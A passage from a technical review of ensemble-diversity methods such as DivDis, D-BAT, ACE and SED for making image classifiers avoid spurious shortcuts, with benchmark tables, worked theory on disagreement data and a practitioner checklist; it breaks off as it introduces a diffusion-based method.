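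On the MNIST-CIFAR collages, DivDis scored above 75%, while the other methods did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Like D-BAT's 73.3%, this figure is an average, so accuracy on the minority images could be only slightly above 50%.

Lee and colleagues also present some separate evidence that the heads had learned different features. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. On the seven training images they show, the two heads predicted the same label, but one relied on the digit and the other on the photograph.

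### Medical images

In Camelyon17, the test images come from a different hospital than the labelled training images. With 455,954 labelled patches and 600,030 unlabelled ones, DivDis reached 90.4% on the test hospital. The best of five other methods that use unlabelled data reached 86.7%, and the other four scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. Lee and colleagues took those five scores from an existing benchmark, whose methods, unlike DivDis, didn't use labelled images from the new setting to choose between heads. DivDis's score falls between D-BAT's two results, 88.8% and 93.1%, although the training setups differ. Nobody has labelled a shortcut in this dataset, so we can't tell from the score which features the heads separated.

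The chest X-rays do have a known shortcut, the drain. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUROC (for the diagnosis itself, not for detecting errors) from 0.717 to 0.737. For patients with a drain, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.902. The head the user would pick therefore relied a little less on the drain, but the improvement is small next to the gains on Waterbirds-CC. Lee and colleagues had also sampled the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which requires someone to know about the shortcut and mark which X-rays show it.

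### When the training set contains minority images

The standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA allow a comparison with methods that learn from exceptions in the training data. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed JTT, which trains an ordinary network briefly and then trains a second one with extra weight on the images that the first got wrong. On Waterbirds, those errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the errors but 1.2% of the training set, so the extra weight gave these exceptions much more influence on the second network.

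JTT has several settings, such as how long to train the first network. Liu and colleagues tuned these settings in two ways, by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels and by average accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table shows worst-group test accuracy after each kind of tuning.

| | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
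|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | Not reported | 47.2% | Not reported |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

On Waterbirds, DivDis and JTT perform about equally if the user has group labels, and DivDis is much better if the user doesn't. JTT needs few group labels, though. When Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to 119 images, JTT still scored 86.9%. Someone who knows the shortcut could label that many images in an afternoon.

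Lee and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a user can tune DivDis with labelled training-type images alone. Across a grid of values for λ₁ and λ₂, the settings that gave high average accuracy on these images also gave high worst-group accuracy on the target images. One likely reason is that some settings make the heads disagree so strongly that they no longer fit the labels, which lowers every score. A user can detect this failure with held-out training-type images, but can't use them to tell whether either head has learned the core feature when the shortcut is completely correlated with the label.

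On CelebA with group labels, DivDis trails JTT by 26 points and improves on ordinary training by only 8. Two other methods in the comparison, neither of which uses group labels during training, scored 64.4% and 77.2%. Group labels made no difference to DivDis's score, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain its low score.

Lee and colleagues don't explain the result, but a limitation they state elsewhere may account for it. DivDis can't produce different heads when only one rule fits the training data well. In standard Waterbirds, a head can label 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone. In standard CelebA, nearly all the blond people are women, but many women aren't blond, so a head that predicted hair colour from gender alone would make many training errors. Every head therefore has to use hair to some extent, which limits how much the heads can differ. They could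 still all make the same mistake about blond men.

The disagreement data could add to the problem if blond people in those images are also nearly all women, because the correct hair-colour labels then aren't independent of gender. The loss would penalise a head for getting hair colour right while another head relied on gender. JTT avoids both difficulties because it uses the labels of the blond men in the training set. On Waterbirds-CC, which has no minority images to weight, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 26.5%.

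### What a shared feature extractor can separate

The heads share an extractor, so they can differ only in how they use its output. If the extractor outputs one number for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and another for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land), one head can put its weight on the bird and the other on the background.

Now suppose the extractor outputs only the single number *bird + 3 × background*:

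| Image | Output | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | −4 | Landbird |
| Waterbird on land | −2 | Waterbird |
| Landbird on water | 2 | Landbird |
| Waterbird on water | 4 | Waterbird |

The output is still different for every image, but the correct labels alternate along the line. A linear head can place only one threshold on that line, so it can't classify all four images correctly. A second D-BAT member wouldn't have this problem, because it has its own extractor and can learn a bird feature from the pixels.

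DivDis can get around the problem by changing the extractor during training. If the heads can't become independent using the current features, the loss pushes the extractor to supply features that let them. Separate heads don't produce variety by themselves. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* explains that heads trained with cross-entropy alone on a frozen extractor can make similar decisions even when their weights differ. This is to be expected for linear heads, because with fixed features and a penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so every random start leads to the same classifier.

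The four-way collages test how many features one extractor can supply. The researchers scored every head on each feature and reported the best head's score for each. Because this is oracle selection, the scores measure what the heads learned collectively, not the performance a user would get. The networks were tiny (3,496 parameters with four heads), and guessing would score 50%.

| | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR photograph |
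|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| DivDis, two heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, four heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Sixteen separate networks, Teney's method | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |

Going from two heads to four added only 68 parameters and raised every score. Independence allows larger ensembles because four heads that use four unrelated features are all independent of one another. If heads were trained to oppose each other instead, a third head in a two-class task couldn't contradict two that already disagree. With four heads, the shared extractor supplied useful information about the digit, the house number and the clothing, but almost none about the photograph, the hardest of the four features. The sixteen separate networks did somewhat better on the photograph, but they also had over fifteen times as many parameters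 and a different loss, so sharing the extractor may not explain the difference.

The loss can reward the extractor for learning a new feature, but the same simplicity bias may keep gradient descent from finding one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that this bias often blocks diverse feature learning in standard training, and reports large benefits from diversity losses in more complex cases. A pretrained extractor that already represents birds and backgrounds separately makes the task much easier, because the heads only need to weight existing features differently. If the extractor discards a detail such as the shape of the beak, no head can use it, and adding more heads won't reveal the resulting errors.

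## Choosing the disagreement data and the network

D-BAT trains each new member to contradict the earlier ones, and DivDis trains several heads to predict independently. Both methods apply these losses to unlabelled images, so the result depends on which images the user supplies and which rules the network can easily learn from them. Benoit and colleagues reran both methods using the published code while varying the images and the network.

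### What the spurious ratio depends on

If the background matches the bird in 700 of a user's 1,000 unlabelled bird photographs, these disagreement data have a spurious ratio of 0.7. At a ratio of 1, classifying by the bird and classifying by the background give the same answer on every image, so no loss calculated from those images can distinguish the two rules.

The ratio depends on both the shortcut and the set of images. If the photographs also differ in brightness, and brightness gives the right label on only 500 of them, the ratio for brightness is 0.5. The ratio can therefore differ between two networks on the same disagreement data if they learned different shortcuts from the same training set.

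### The two losses on a square

Benoit and colleagues' Proposition 1 uses the square from Lee and colleagues' toy task, with labelled points only in the upper-left (class 0) and lower-right (class 1) quarters. The horizontal coordinate again gives the true label, and the vertical one is now the shortcut. The other two quarters contain the minority examples.

Each member is fully confident and has a straight decision boundary through the centre. The first member has learned the shortcut exactly, and the second is trained to disagree with the first. For DivDis, the proof uses a sequential version, DivDis-Seq, which differs from D-BAT only in its loss.

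At a ratio of 0, the disagreement data fill only the minority quarters. To contradict the first member there, the second must assign the upper-right quarter to class 1 and the lower-left to class 0. A vertical boundary does this, as does any boundary rotated from vertical towards the reversed shortcut, but only the vertical one also labels every training point correctly. D-BAT therefore produces the true rule. The DivDis-Seq loss is lowest when the members agree on half of the points, so its boundary is the diagonal that halves both minority quarters. This boundary fits the training labels but misclassifies half of the minority points.

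At a ratio of 0.5, the disagreement data cover the whole square. DivDis-Seq then finds the true rule, for the same reason that independence favoured classifying by the bird when the four groups of images were equally common. D-BAT's loss is lowest when the second member learns the reversed shortcut, which contradicts the first member everywhere, including in the training quarters.

We can also work out what happens to DivDis-Seq in between. Let *r* be the ratio and *a* the second member's accuracy on minority points. The members agree on all the majority points and on the minority points that the second member gets wrong, so independence requires

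*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) = 1/2, which gives *a* = 1 / (2(1 − *r*))

| Spurious ratio | D-BAT, accuracy on the whole square | DivDis-Seq, accuracy on minority points | DivDis-Seq, accuracy on the whole square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The D-BAT column follows the proof, in which any ratio above 0 produces the reversed shortcut, but in the experiments the boundary turned gradually as the ratio rose.

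### Does D-BAT really give up the training labels?

The reversed shortcut misclassifies every training point, which is strange for a method that also minimises the training loss. Benoit and colleagues explain in their appendix that, if both members are fully confident, D-BAT's loss becomes infinite when they agree on even one point in the disagreement data. They conclude that the second member must reverse the shortcut regardless of the training loss or the weight α on the diversity loss.

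That argument has a gap. A fully confident wrong answer makes cross-entropy infinite too, so at a ratio of 0.5 every possible boundary has an infinite total loss, and the proof doesn't establish that any one of them is best. The proof works if the training loss is bounded, as a count of errors is.

Real networks aren't fully confident, and for them the outcome depends on α. Suppose the first member is certain and the second is flexible but can't tell disagreement images from training images. On a majority image, the training loss pulls the second member towards the true label with weight 1, and the diversity loss pulls it towards the opposite label with weight α*r*. The total loss is lowest when the second member gives the true label a probability of 1/(1 + α*r*). When *r* is 0.5, that probability is 67% if α is 1 and 29% if α is 5. On minority images, only the diversity loss applies, and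 it pulls towards the correct label. So this idealised member would classify every image correctly if α were below 1/*r*.

Benoit and colleagues used an α of 5 in their main D-BAT experiments on collages, well above that limit at a ratio of 0.5. Even when they picked the best α for each ratio, using labelled validation images with balanced shortcuts, D-BAT still did best at a ratio of 0. Larger values of α generally worked better, probably because a weak diversity loss leaves a real network relying on the shortcut, which it learns first.

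A disagreement loss that is too strong at least shows up as errors on the training data. With a small neural network instead of a straight boundary, D-BAT misclassified training points at ratios of 0.25 and 0.5, while DivDis-Seq didn't.

### Collages and faces

On the MNIST-CIFAR collages, Benoit and colleagues set the ratio exactly by choosing how often a 0 appeared with a car. They trained a small convolutional network and tested the best member on balanced images. D-BAT was most accurate at a ratio of 0, and both versions of DivDis at 0.5. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these ratios and approached 50% as the ratio approached 1. The clothing collages showed a similar pattern.

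They then used portraits, with hair colour as the label and gender as a completely correlated shortcut. (They call this CelebA-CC, but it isn't one of the four tasks that Lee and colleagues built under that name.) Average test accuracy was as follows:

| | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method again does best at the ratio the theory predicts, but its results at ratios of 0 and 0.5 differ by less than 2 points. DivDis-Seq is also no worse than D-BAT at a ratio of 0, where D-BAT should have the advantage. The large drop comes at a ratio of 1. On these face images, having some that contradict the shortcut mattered much more than having exactly the right proportion of them.

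This matters in practice because a shortcut that was always right in training will often be right for most newly collected images too. A user who simply gathers photographs may end up with a ratio of 0.9, close to the end of the range where both methods fail.

### A replication and a loss that adapts

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in separate experiments, reported in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They tested both methods on six datasets with complete correlation, including Waterbirds-CC and a language task. On average across the six, DivDis did best when the shortcut was right on half of the disagreement data, and D-BAT did best when the shortcut was always wrong. They scored members on how well the members recovered both the core feature and the shortcut, and used the true test labels to match members to features.

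D-BAT's median score was low at every ratio. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to datasets where neither feature is much simpler than the other. On those datasets, the first member uses a mixture of the two features, so training the next member to disagree with it doesn't isolate either one.

They also show that 0.5 is DivDis's best ratio only when the classes are balanced. The loss reaches zero when the two rules are statistically independent, and how often independent rules agree depends on how common each answer is. If 80% of the birds are landbirds and 80% of the backgrounds are land, independent rules agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images, so the best ratio is 0.68. In one version of their hair-colour data, uneven class shares made the best ratio about 0.25.

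Their own method, ACE, needs only a lower limit on how often the rules differ. It trains two heads together on the labelled images. In each batch of disagreement data, it picks the images on which the heads are most likely to disagree and trains them to disagree more confidently on only those images. If the user sets the limit at 10%, ACE picks about a tenth of the batch. The correct pair of rules can then reach zero loss if the rules differ on at least that many images, with enough of each kind of disagreement.

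In the experiments, the limit still had to be fairly close to the share of images on which the shortcut was wrong. With a limit of 10%, ACE beat the other methods when the shortcut was wrong on 10% of images, but its accuracy fell as that share rose. With a limit of 50%, it beat them whenever the shortcut was wrong on at least half of the images, and did poorly below that. On the standard Waterbirds data, which include some minority images, ACE with the 50% limit had a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, against 67.7% for DivDis, 51.1% for ordinary training and 33.1% for D-BAT. The gap between ACE and DivDis is smaller than the variation between DivDis's runs.

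ACE can also estimate the ratio without labels from the new setting. The user trains it with several limits and compares the loss on held-out images. The loss should stay low until the limit exceeds the share of images on which the rules differ, because beyond that point the heads must contradict each other on images where both rules give the same answer. This signal was very strong on artificial datasets and moderately strong on realistic ones. But Daniels and colleagues knew the true ratios and test results when they chose their cut-off for "low", so nobody yet knows how well the estimate would work on a new dataset. Two of the authors work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the study, and a patent on the method is pending.

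### Why diversity alone guarantees nothing

Even with ideal disagreement data, members can differ from one another without any of them being right. Benoit and colleagues prove this in Proposition 2 using a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. Take the four rows of a 4 by 4 Hadamard matrix and their negations, and read +1 as "waterbird" (W) and −1 as "landbird" (L). This gives eight ways to label four photographs:

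| Rule | Waterbird on water | Landbird on land | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the bird (the truth) | W | L | W | L | 100% |
| Go by the background | W | L | L | W | 50% |
| Reverse the background | L | W | W | L | 50% |
| Always "waterbird" | W | W | W | W | 50% |
| Always "landbird" | L | L | L | L | 50% |
| "Waterbird" if bird and background match | W | W | L | L | 50% |
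| "Waterbird" if they don't match | L | L | W | W | 50% |
| Reverse the bird | L | W | L | W | 0% |

Any two of these rules agree on either two photographs or none. An ensemble of the seven wrong rules is therefore very diverse, since no pair agrees on more than half of the photographs, but no member does better than guessing.

The same construction works for larger sets. N images allow 2N − 1 such members if a Hadamard matrix of size N exists, as it does for every power of two. For example, 4,096 images allow 8,191 members, all at or below 50%.

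The proposition shows that such an ensemble can exist, but training may not produce it. The proposition also doesn't restrict how members label new images, even ones that closely resemble training images. If we require members to label the two majority photographs in the table correctly, only the bird and background rules remain. With thousands of minority photographs, members could again divide them up in countless ways. Which division a member learns then depends on what is easy for its network to learn.

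Benoit and colleagues checked whether real members label images arbitrarily. They trained two new networks from different random starts, using some of a member's predictions as labels, and measured how often the two agreed on other images. Labels that follow a rule networks can learn should give high agreement. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, agreement was 0.63 for random labels and 0.83 for the true ones. It was 0.82 for labels from D-BAT members and 0.81 for labels from DivDis members, so these members had learned regular patterns. But their accuracy was only 60.1% and 57.3%, which shows that a pattern networks learn easily can still have little to do with the intended label.

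A related limit applies to methods that learn from labelled data collected in several environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the shortcut behaves the same way in every environment, even unlimited data may not identify the right features.

### How much the network matters

If the network's preferences decide which rule a second member learns, changing the architecture or the pretraining should change the result. Benoit and colleagues tried ten combinations, all but two of them pretrained on ImageNet. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are ways of pretraining on images without labels, and ViT is a Vision Transformer. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC for six of the ten:

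| Network | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50, labelled ImageNet | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
| ViT, labelled ImageNet | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |

The D-BAT figures are for the second member, and the DivDis figures are for the better of two heads.

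These are the average accuracies on Office-Home:

| Network | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50, labelled ImageNet | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT, MAE | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
| ViT, labelled ImageNet | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

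Using the second-best network instead of the best lowers performance by 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and dataset. The ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled images is best on Waterbirds-CC, and the ViT pretrained on labelled images on Office-Home. ImageNet accuracy doesn't predict which network will do best. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy of those compared but was well behind the best on both datasets.

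The diversity loss also contributes different amounts on the two datasets. With the best network on Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT adds 37.6 points to ordinary training. On Office-Home, switching from the ResNet to the ViT adds 17.6 points to ordinary training, and D-BAT adds another 3.3. DivDis lowers accuracy on Office-Home with most of these networks. Someone whose data has no strong shortcut would gain more from trying a second pretrained network than from either diversity loss.

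Small differences in these tables are weak evidence. DivDis scores 70.5% here, but Lee and colleagues got 82.4% with the same kind of network. Benoit and colleagues used another copy of Waterbirds and turned off the random image alterations that DivDis normally applies in training. In a separate experiment in their appendix, DivDis scores 81.3% with a pretrained ResNet-50, so the setup alone can shift the result by about 10 points.

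### Extra members don't make up for the wrong network

On Waterbirds-CC, training more members did not compensate for a poor network, although any added member could have found the core feature. Benoit and colleagues tested this with the second-best network for each method. D-BAT's best score stayed at 57.1% as the ensemble grew from two members to five, because the third, fourth and fifth members scored only about 45% each. The best DivDis head stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%.

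On Office-Home, a third D-BAT member raised the best score from 61.9% to 62.6%, and further members didn't help. DivDis's accuracy fell from 55.9% with two heads to 53.1% with five. Its accuracy dropped further with as many as 64 heads on Waterbirds-CC. Benoit and colleagues suspect that averaging the loss over every pair of heads weakens the pressure on any one pair to disagree, and suggest penalising the most similar pair instead.

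### The same images can suit one network and defeat another

To show that the choice of network and the choice of images interact, Benoit and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 classes into two sets of five and used these sets as the true labels. They took two artificial labellings from an automated search, one that a plain feedforward network learns easily and one that a ResNet-18 learns easily. The training set contained only images on which both labellings matched the true labels, so each labelling was a perfect shortcut on that set.

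They prepared two sets of disagreement data. In one, the feedforward network's shortcut was always wrong and the ResNet's was right half the time. In the other, these were swapped. D-BAT's second member had the following accuracy:

| Shortcut that is always wrong | Feedforward network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The feedforward network's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Changing only the unlabelled images reversed which network succeeded. Each network did well when its own shortcut had a ratio of 0, where D-BAT works best, and scored near chance when that ratio was 0.5. A second pair, a ViT and a ResNet-18, showed a weaker reversal, scoring 76.4% and 58.1% in one case and 68.1% and 79.0% in the other.

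The test images had the same mix as the disagreement data. A member that merely reversed the first one's answers on such images would also have scored well, so the high scores don't prove that the second member learned the object categories. The researchers also built the data to produce this effect, and they tested only D-BAT. Still, the experiment shows that a network that succeeds on one set of unlabelled images may not succeed on another.

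### A checklist for an unknown shortcut

A user who doesn't know the shortcut can't sort images by it, but can still estimate the relevant ratio from a small labelled sample of the disagreement data. The first member's accuracy on that data is the ratio for whatever rule that member has learned.

1. Collect unlabelled images that contain the same classes as the training set and come from where the classifier will be used. Include places where the usual associations are likely to break. If no such images exist, the standard forms of D-BAT and DivDis won't work, and the user needs a variant such as the one by Rubinstein and colleagues, which does without a separate unlabelled set.

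2. Train an ordinary network and label about 100 of the new images at random. If the network gets 52 right, the ratio is about 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.62. Don't label only the images that the network finds uncertain. As *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains, a model that relies on a shortcut can be confident about exactly the images it gets wrong, so that sample would miss them.

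3. Look at the errors. Blurred images or unfamiliar equipment also lower accuracy, and would make the ratio look lower than it is. If the errors share a background or a marking, the user may have found the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reviews more systematic ways to search for one. All but one of the correction methods it compares need group labels, which the user can add once the shortcut is known.

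4. Work out how often independent rules would agree, using the class shares in the labelled sample and in the network's predictions. If the estimated ratio is near that figure, use DivDis. If it is near 0, use D-BAT. If it is higher but still clearly below 1, ACE with a low limit is the better-supported choice, though the evidence comes from its developers. If the network gets nearly every image right, the new images contain almost nothing that contradicts its rule, and the user should look for others.

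5. Repeat the estimate for at least one other pretrained network, because it may have learned a different shortcut. Don't choose between networks by their accuracy on training-type images. Better accuracy there often goes with better accuracy elsewhere, but *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that this pattern often comes from pooling different kinds of test image, and identifies coherent subsets where it fails.

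6. Start with two members. If neither does well on the labelled minority images, change the network or the disagreement data before adding more.

7. Check that every member still fits the training labels. If a D-BAT member starts to misclassify them, α is probably too high for this ratio. A good fit doesn't show that α is right, though. Lee and colleagues recommend tuning DivDis on training-type images, but Daniels and colleagues found that its loss on such images was uncorrelated with its test accuracy under complete correlation. For D-BAT the two were strongly related.

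Benoit and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, mixing the two diversity losses according to the estimated ratio and giving each member a different architecture or pretraining. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) provides some support for the second idea. It paired a network given only small patches of an image with one given only its edges, and let them learn from each other's predictions on unlabelled images. On a hair-colour task built from CelebA, the patch network improved by 27% over training on its own predictions. The shortcut was absent from the unlabelled images, so the edge network's predictions there could contradict the shortcut. Training each network separately and combining them afterwards didn't help.

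## Forcing diversity without unlabelled data from the target setting

D-BAT and DivDis both need unlabelled images on which the shortcut sometimes gives the wrong answer. Someone with only the training set has no such images and needs another way to make members differ. Researchers have tried penalising members for responding to the same parts of the training images, making them disagree about the hardest training images, and generating artificial images for them to disagree about. They have also compared a network with an earlier or weakened version of itself.

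### Penalising members for using the same pixels

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) compares members by their *input gradients*, which measure how much a network's output would change if each input value changed slightly. If a network classifies a collage of a digit and a photograph by the digit, its gradient is large for the digit's pixels and close to zero for the photograph's.

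For two members with outputs *g*₁ and *g*₂, the penalty on a training image *x* is the dot product of their gradients:

δ = ∇*g*₁(*x*) · ∇*g*₂(*x*)

Each output here is the score of the member's top class. All members train at once, and the total loss is their classification loss plus λ times the sum of δ over every pair of members and every training image.

In the logistic model with two weights, the gradient of *z* is the pair of weights. If two members both learn (1.5, 0.5), their gradients have a dot product of 2.5. If one learns (5/3, 0) and the other (0, 5), the dot product is 0, and both still give every training example a margin of 5. The penalty therefore favours a pair in which one member uses only the shortcut and the other only the core feature.

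Training members to have different input gradients works without disagreement data because the training labels fix each member's output on the training images but not how that output changes nearby. The members' predictions then differ more on images further from the training data.

Teney and colleagues tested the penalty on the four-way collages, using small networks that took raw pixels as input. The table shows the best member's accuracy on each feature, with that member chosen by oracle selection. Random guessing would score 50%.

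| | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 members, different seeds only | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 members, gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 members, gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 members, gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Each member typically did well on only one of the four features. Dropout, spectral decoupling and two penalties on gradient size left accuracy on the three harder features at 55% or below, so the improvement came from comparing members with one another. The networks were small enough to train 96 of them together on a laptop.

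The method needs many members because two gradients can be unrelated even when both members use the same feature. For example, one member could use the left half of a digit and another the right half. Similarly, when Teney and colleagues trained members one after another, each new member relied on a different pixel of the digit, and none used the other parts of the collage. Training all the members together worked better, whereas D-BAT was more stable when its members were trained in sequence.

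Pagliardini and colleagues tried the gradient penalty on collages of two digits, with only two members. With settings that gave up some accuracy for diversity, no pair of members learned either digit especially well. With settings that kept accuracy near 100%, the members used the harder digit only slightly more. D-BAT's second member did learn the harder digit, but D-BAT also used disagreement data. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient penalty might do better with more members.

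For real photographs, Teney and colleagues trained the members on the output of a frozen, pretrained ResNet and compared their gradients with respect to that output. The members can therefore use only the features that the ResNet extracts, as with DivDis's shared extractor. Pagliardini and colleagues object that simplicity bias may already have made the ResNet discard the feature the user needs.

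The gains on photographs were much smaller. In the Biased Activity Recognition dataset, the training photographs show six activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs show them in different places, such as climbing on ice. With 64 members, the penalty raised the best member's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. Two ordinary penalties, which don't compare members, reached 67.0%. The averaged prediction improved from 63.1% to 66.1% because the more complex rules happened to be better here, but Teney and colleagues warn that averaging won't help in general.

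On PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, the best member's average accuracy on an unseen style rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. Picking the best of 64 members by their test scores could produce a gain by luck, so the researchers tested the member that did best on the art images on a different photograph collection. Its AUROC for recognising horses and people was 0.797, against 0.746 for the best ordinary member. This is fairly good evidence that the chosen member had learned something useful.

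The number of members remains hard to choose. With too few, one member may mix the core feature with the shortcut, and with too many, several members may each learn a different part of the core feature.

### Disagreeing about the hardest training images

Rubinstein and colleagues apply D-BAT's loss to the training images themselves, in a method called Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED). The obvious difficulty is that the classification loss pushes every member towards the same label on those images. SED concentrates the disagreement on images the ensemble finds hard by giving each image *n* the weight

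*w*ₙ = *L*ₙ / *L̄*²

Here *L*ₙ is the cross-entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction on the image, and *L̄* is the average of that loss over the batch. When *L̄* is 0.5, an image with a loss of 2 has a weight of 8, and one with a loss of 0.05 has a weight of 0.2. An untrained ensemble guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has an average loss of about 6.9, so a typical image has a weight of only 0.14. The disagreement loss therefore stays weak until the ensemble is accurate enough for a high loss to indicate a hard image.

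Comparing every pair of members would be slow, since five members make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225. SED instead compares one random pair for each batch. With five members, this cut the time for one pass through ImageNet from 585 seconds to 53. The researchers trained only the last two layers of each network, as in their test of D-BAT's loss.

They tested the ensembles on ImageNet-A, 7,500 photographs collected because a standard ResNet misclassifies them. A single network scored 37.9%. The accuracies below are for the members' combined prediction.

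| | Five members | Fifty members |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 39.9% | 38.8% |
| Varied hyperparameters | 39.9% | 42.5% |
| DivDis | 36.3% | Not reported |
| D-BAT's loss, trained simultaneously | 37.8% | Not reported |
| SED | 43.0% | 50.6% |

DivDis and the D-BAT loss both did worse than an ordinary ensemble, even though they had a separate set of images to disagree about. SED did best at both ensemble sizes, and its lead over ensembles with varied hyperparameters grew to 8.1 points with fifty members. The improvement appeared only when the members' predictions were combined, as SED's best single member was only about as good as the best from other methods.

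It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the disagreement loss. In a separate comparison, five SED members scored 42.4% when the loss was applied to one random pair per batch, but only 37.6% when it was applied to all ten pairs, which is no better than a single network. Rubinstein and colleagues also noticed that selecting members at random sometimes produced diversity without any disagreement loss. The gain also seems to depend on the network. With a ResNet-18, SED and an ordinary ensemble differed in accuracy by at most 0.2 points on all five test sets.

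ImageNet-A has no labelled shortcut, so the researchers' smaller experiment on Waterbirds is more relevant to shared shortcut errors. They trained four members on the standard training set, comparing all pairs, and measured worst-group accuracy:

| | Best member (oracle selection) | Combined prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| D-BAT's loss | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| DivDis | 87.2% | 78.3% |
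| SED | 83.5% | 80.6% |

SED's combined prediction was the most accurate, even though only the other two methods could use the Waterbirds validation images as disagreement data. But the standard training set contains some minority images. An ensemble that relies on the background gets many of these wrong at first, so SED gives them large weights. If the correlation between bird type and background were complete, the hardest training image might be a blurred gull over water, and members could disagree about it without learning anything new about birds.

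### Measuring disagreement with the Predictive Diversity Score

Rubinstein and colleagues also propose a new measure of disagreement, the *Predictive Diversity Score* (PDS). For each class, it takes the highest probability that any member gives to that class, and then averages these maxima over the C classes:

PDS = (1/C) Σ_c maxₘ *p*ₘ(*c*)

The values here, like those reported in the paper, leave out the division by C. If every member is certain, the score is the number of different labels they predict. When all five members give the gull a 0.99 probability of being a landbird, the score is 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, the minimum. If one of them switches to 0.01, the score rises to 1.98. If all five give both classes 0.5, the score is again 1. Like mutual information, PDS therefore does not detect errors that all members share.

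The researchers used PDS to distinguish ordinary ImageNet images from unfamiliar ones. An SED ensemble tuned to detect new categories averaged 1.36 different labels on ordinary images, but 4.68 on one collection of new categories and 4.11 on another. PDS separated these collections from ordinary images with AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.941. A single network's highest class probability achieved 0.958 and 0.909, so the improvement was modest. The SED ensemble was also less accurate on ordinary images, at 82.9% against 85.5% for an ordinary ensemble. Mutual information did much worse than PDS on SED ensembles, with AUROCs of 0.586 and 0.576, and the researchers don't explain why.

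The ensemble that was best at detecting corrupted images had a more serious problem. Its five members predicted five different labels on heavily corrupted images, on slightly corrupted images and on ordinary validation images. PDS could still separate the groups to some extent, because it averaged 3.98 on ordinary images, 4.16 on slightly corrupted ones and 4.46 on heavily corrupted ones. But the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary images was 1.0%. A high detection score can therefore come from an ensemble that is useless as a classifier. (Other results in the paper pair similar detection scores with 85.3% accuracy, probably because the researchers tuned separate ensembles for classification and detection.)

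### Generating images that break the correlation

A user without suitable disagreement data could try to make some. Pagliardini and colleagues slightly altered training inputs to make two members disagree as much as possible. This worked for points in a plane but not for images, because deep networks are so sensitive to tiny changes that members can disagree about an altered image while using the same features.

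*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) presents DiffDiv, a method that generates new images with a diffusion model. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image. The model trains only on the completely correlated images, but it can produce combinations of features that are missing from them.

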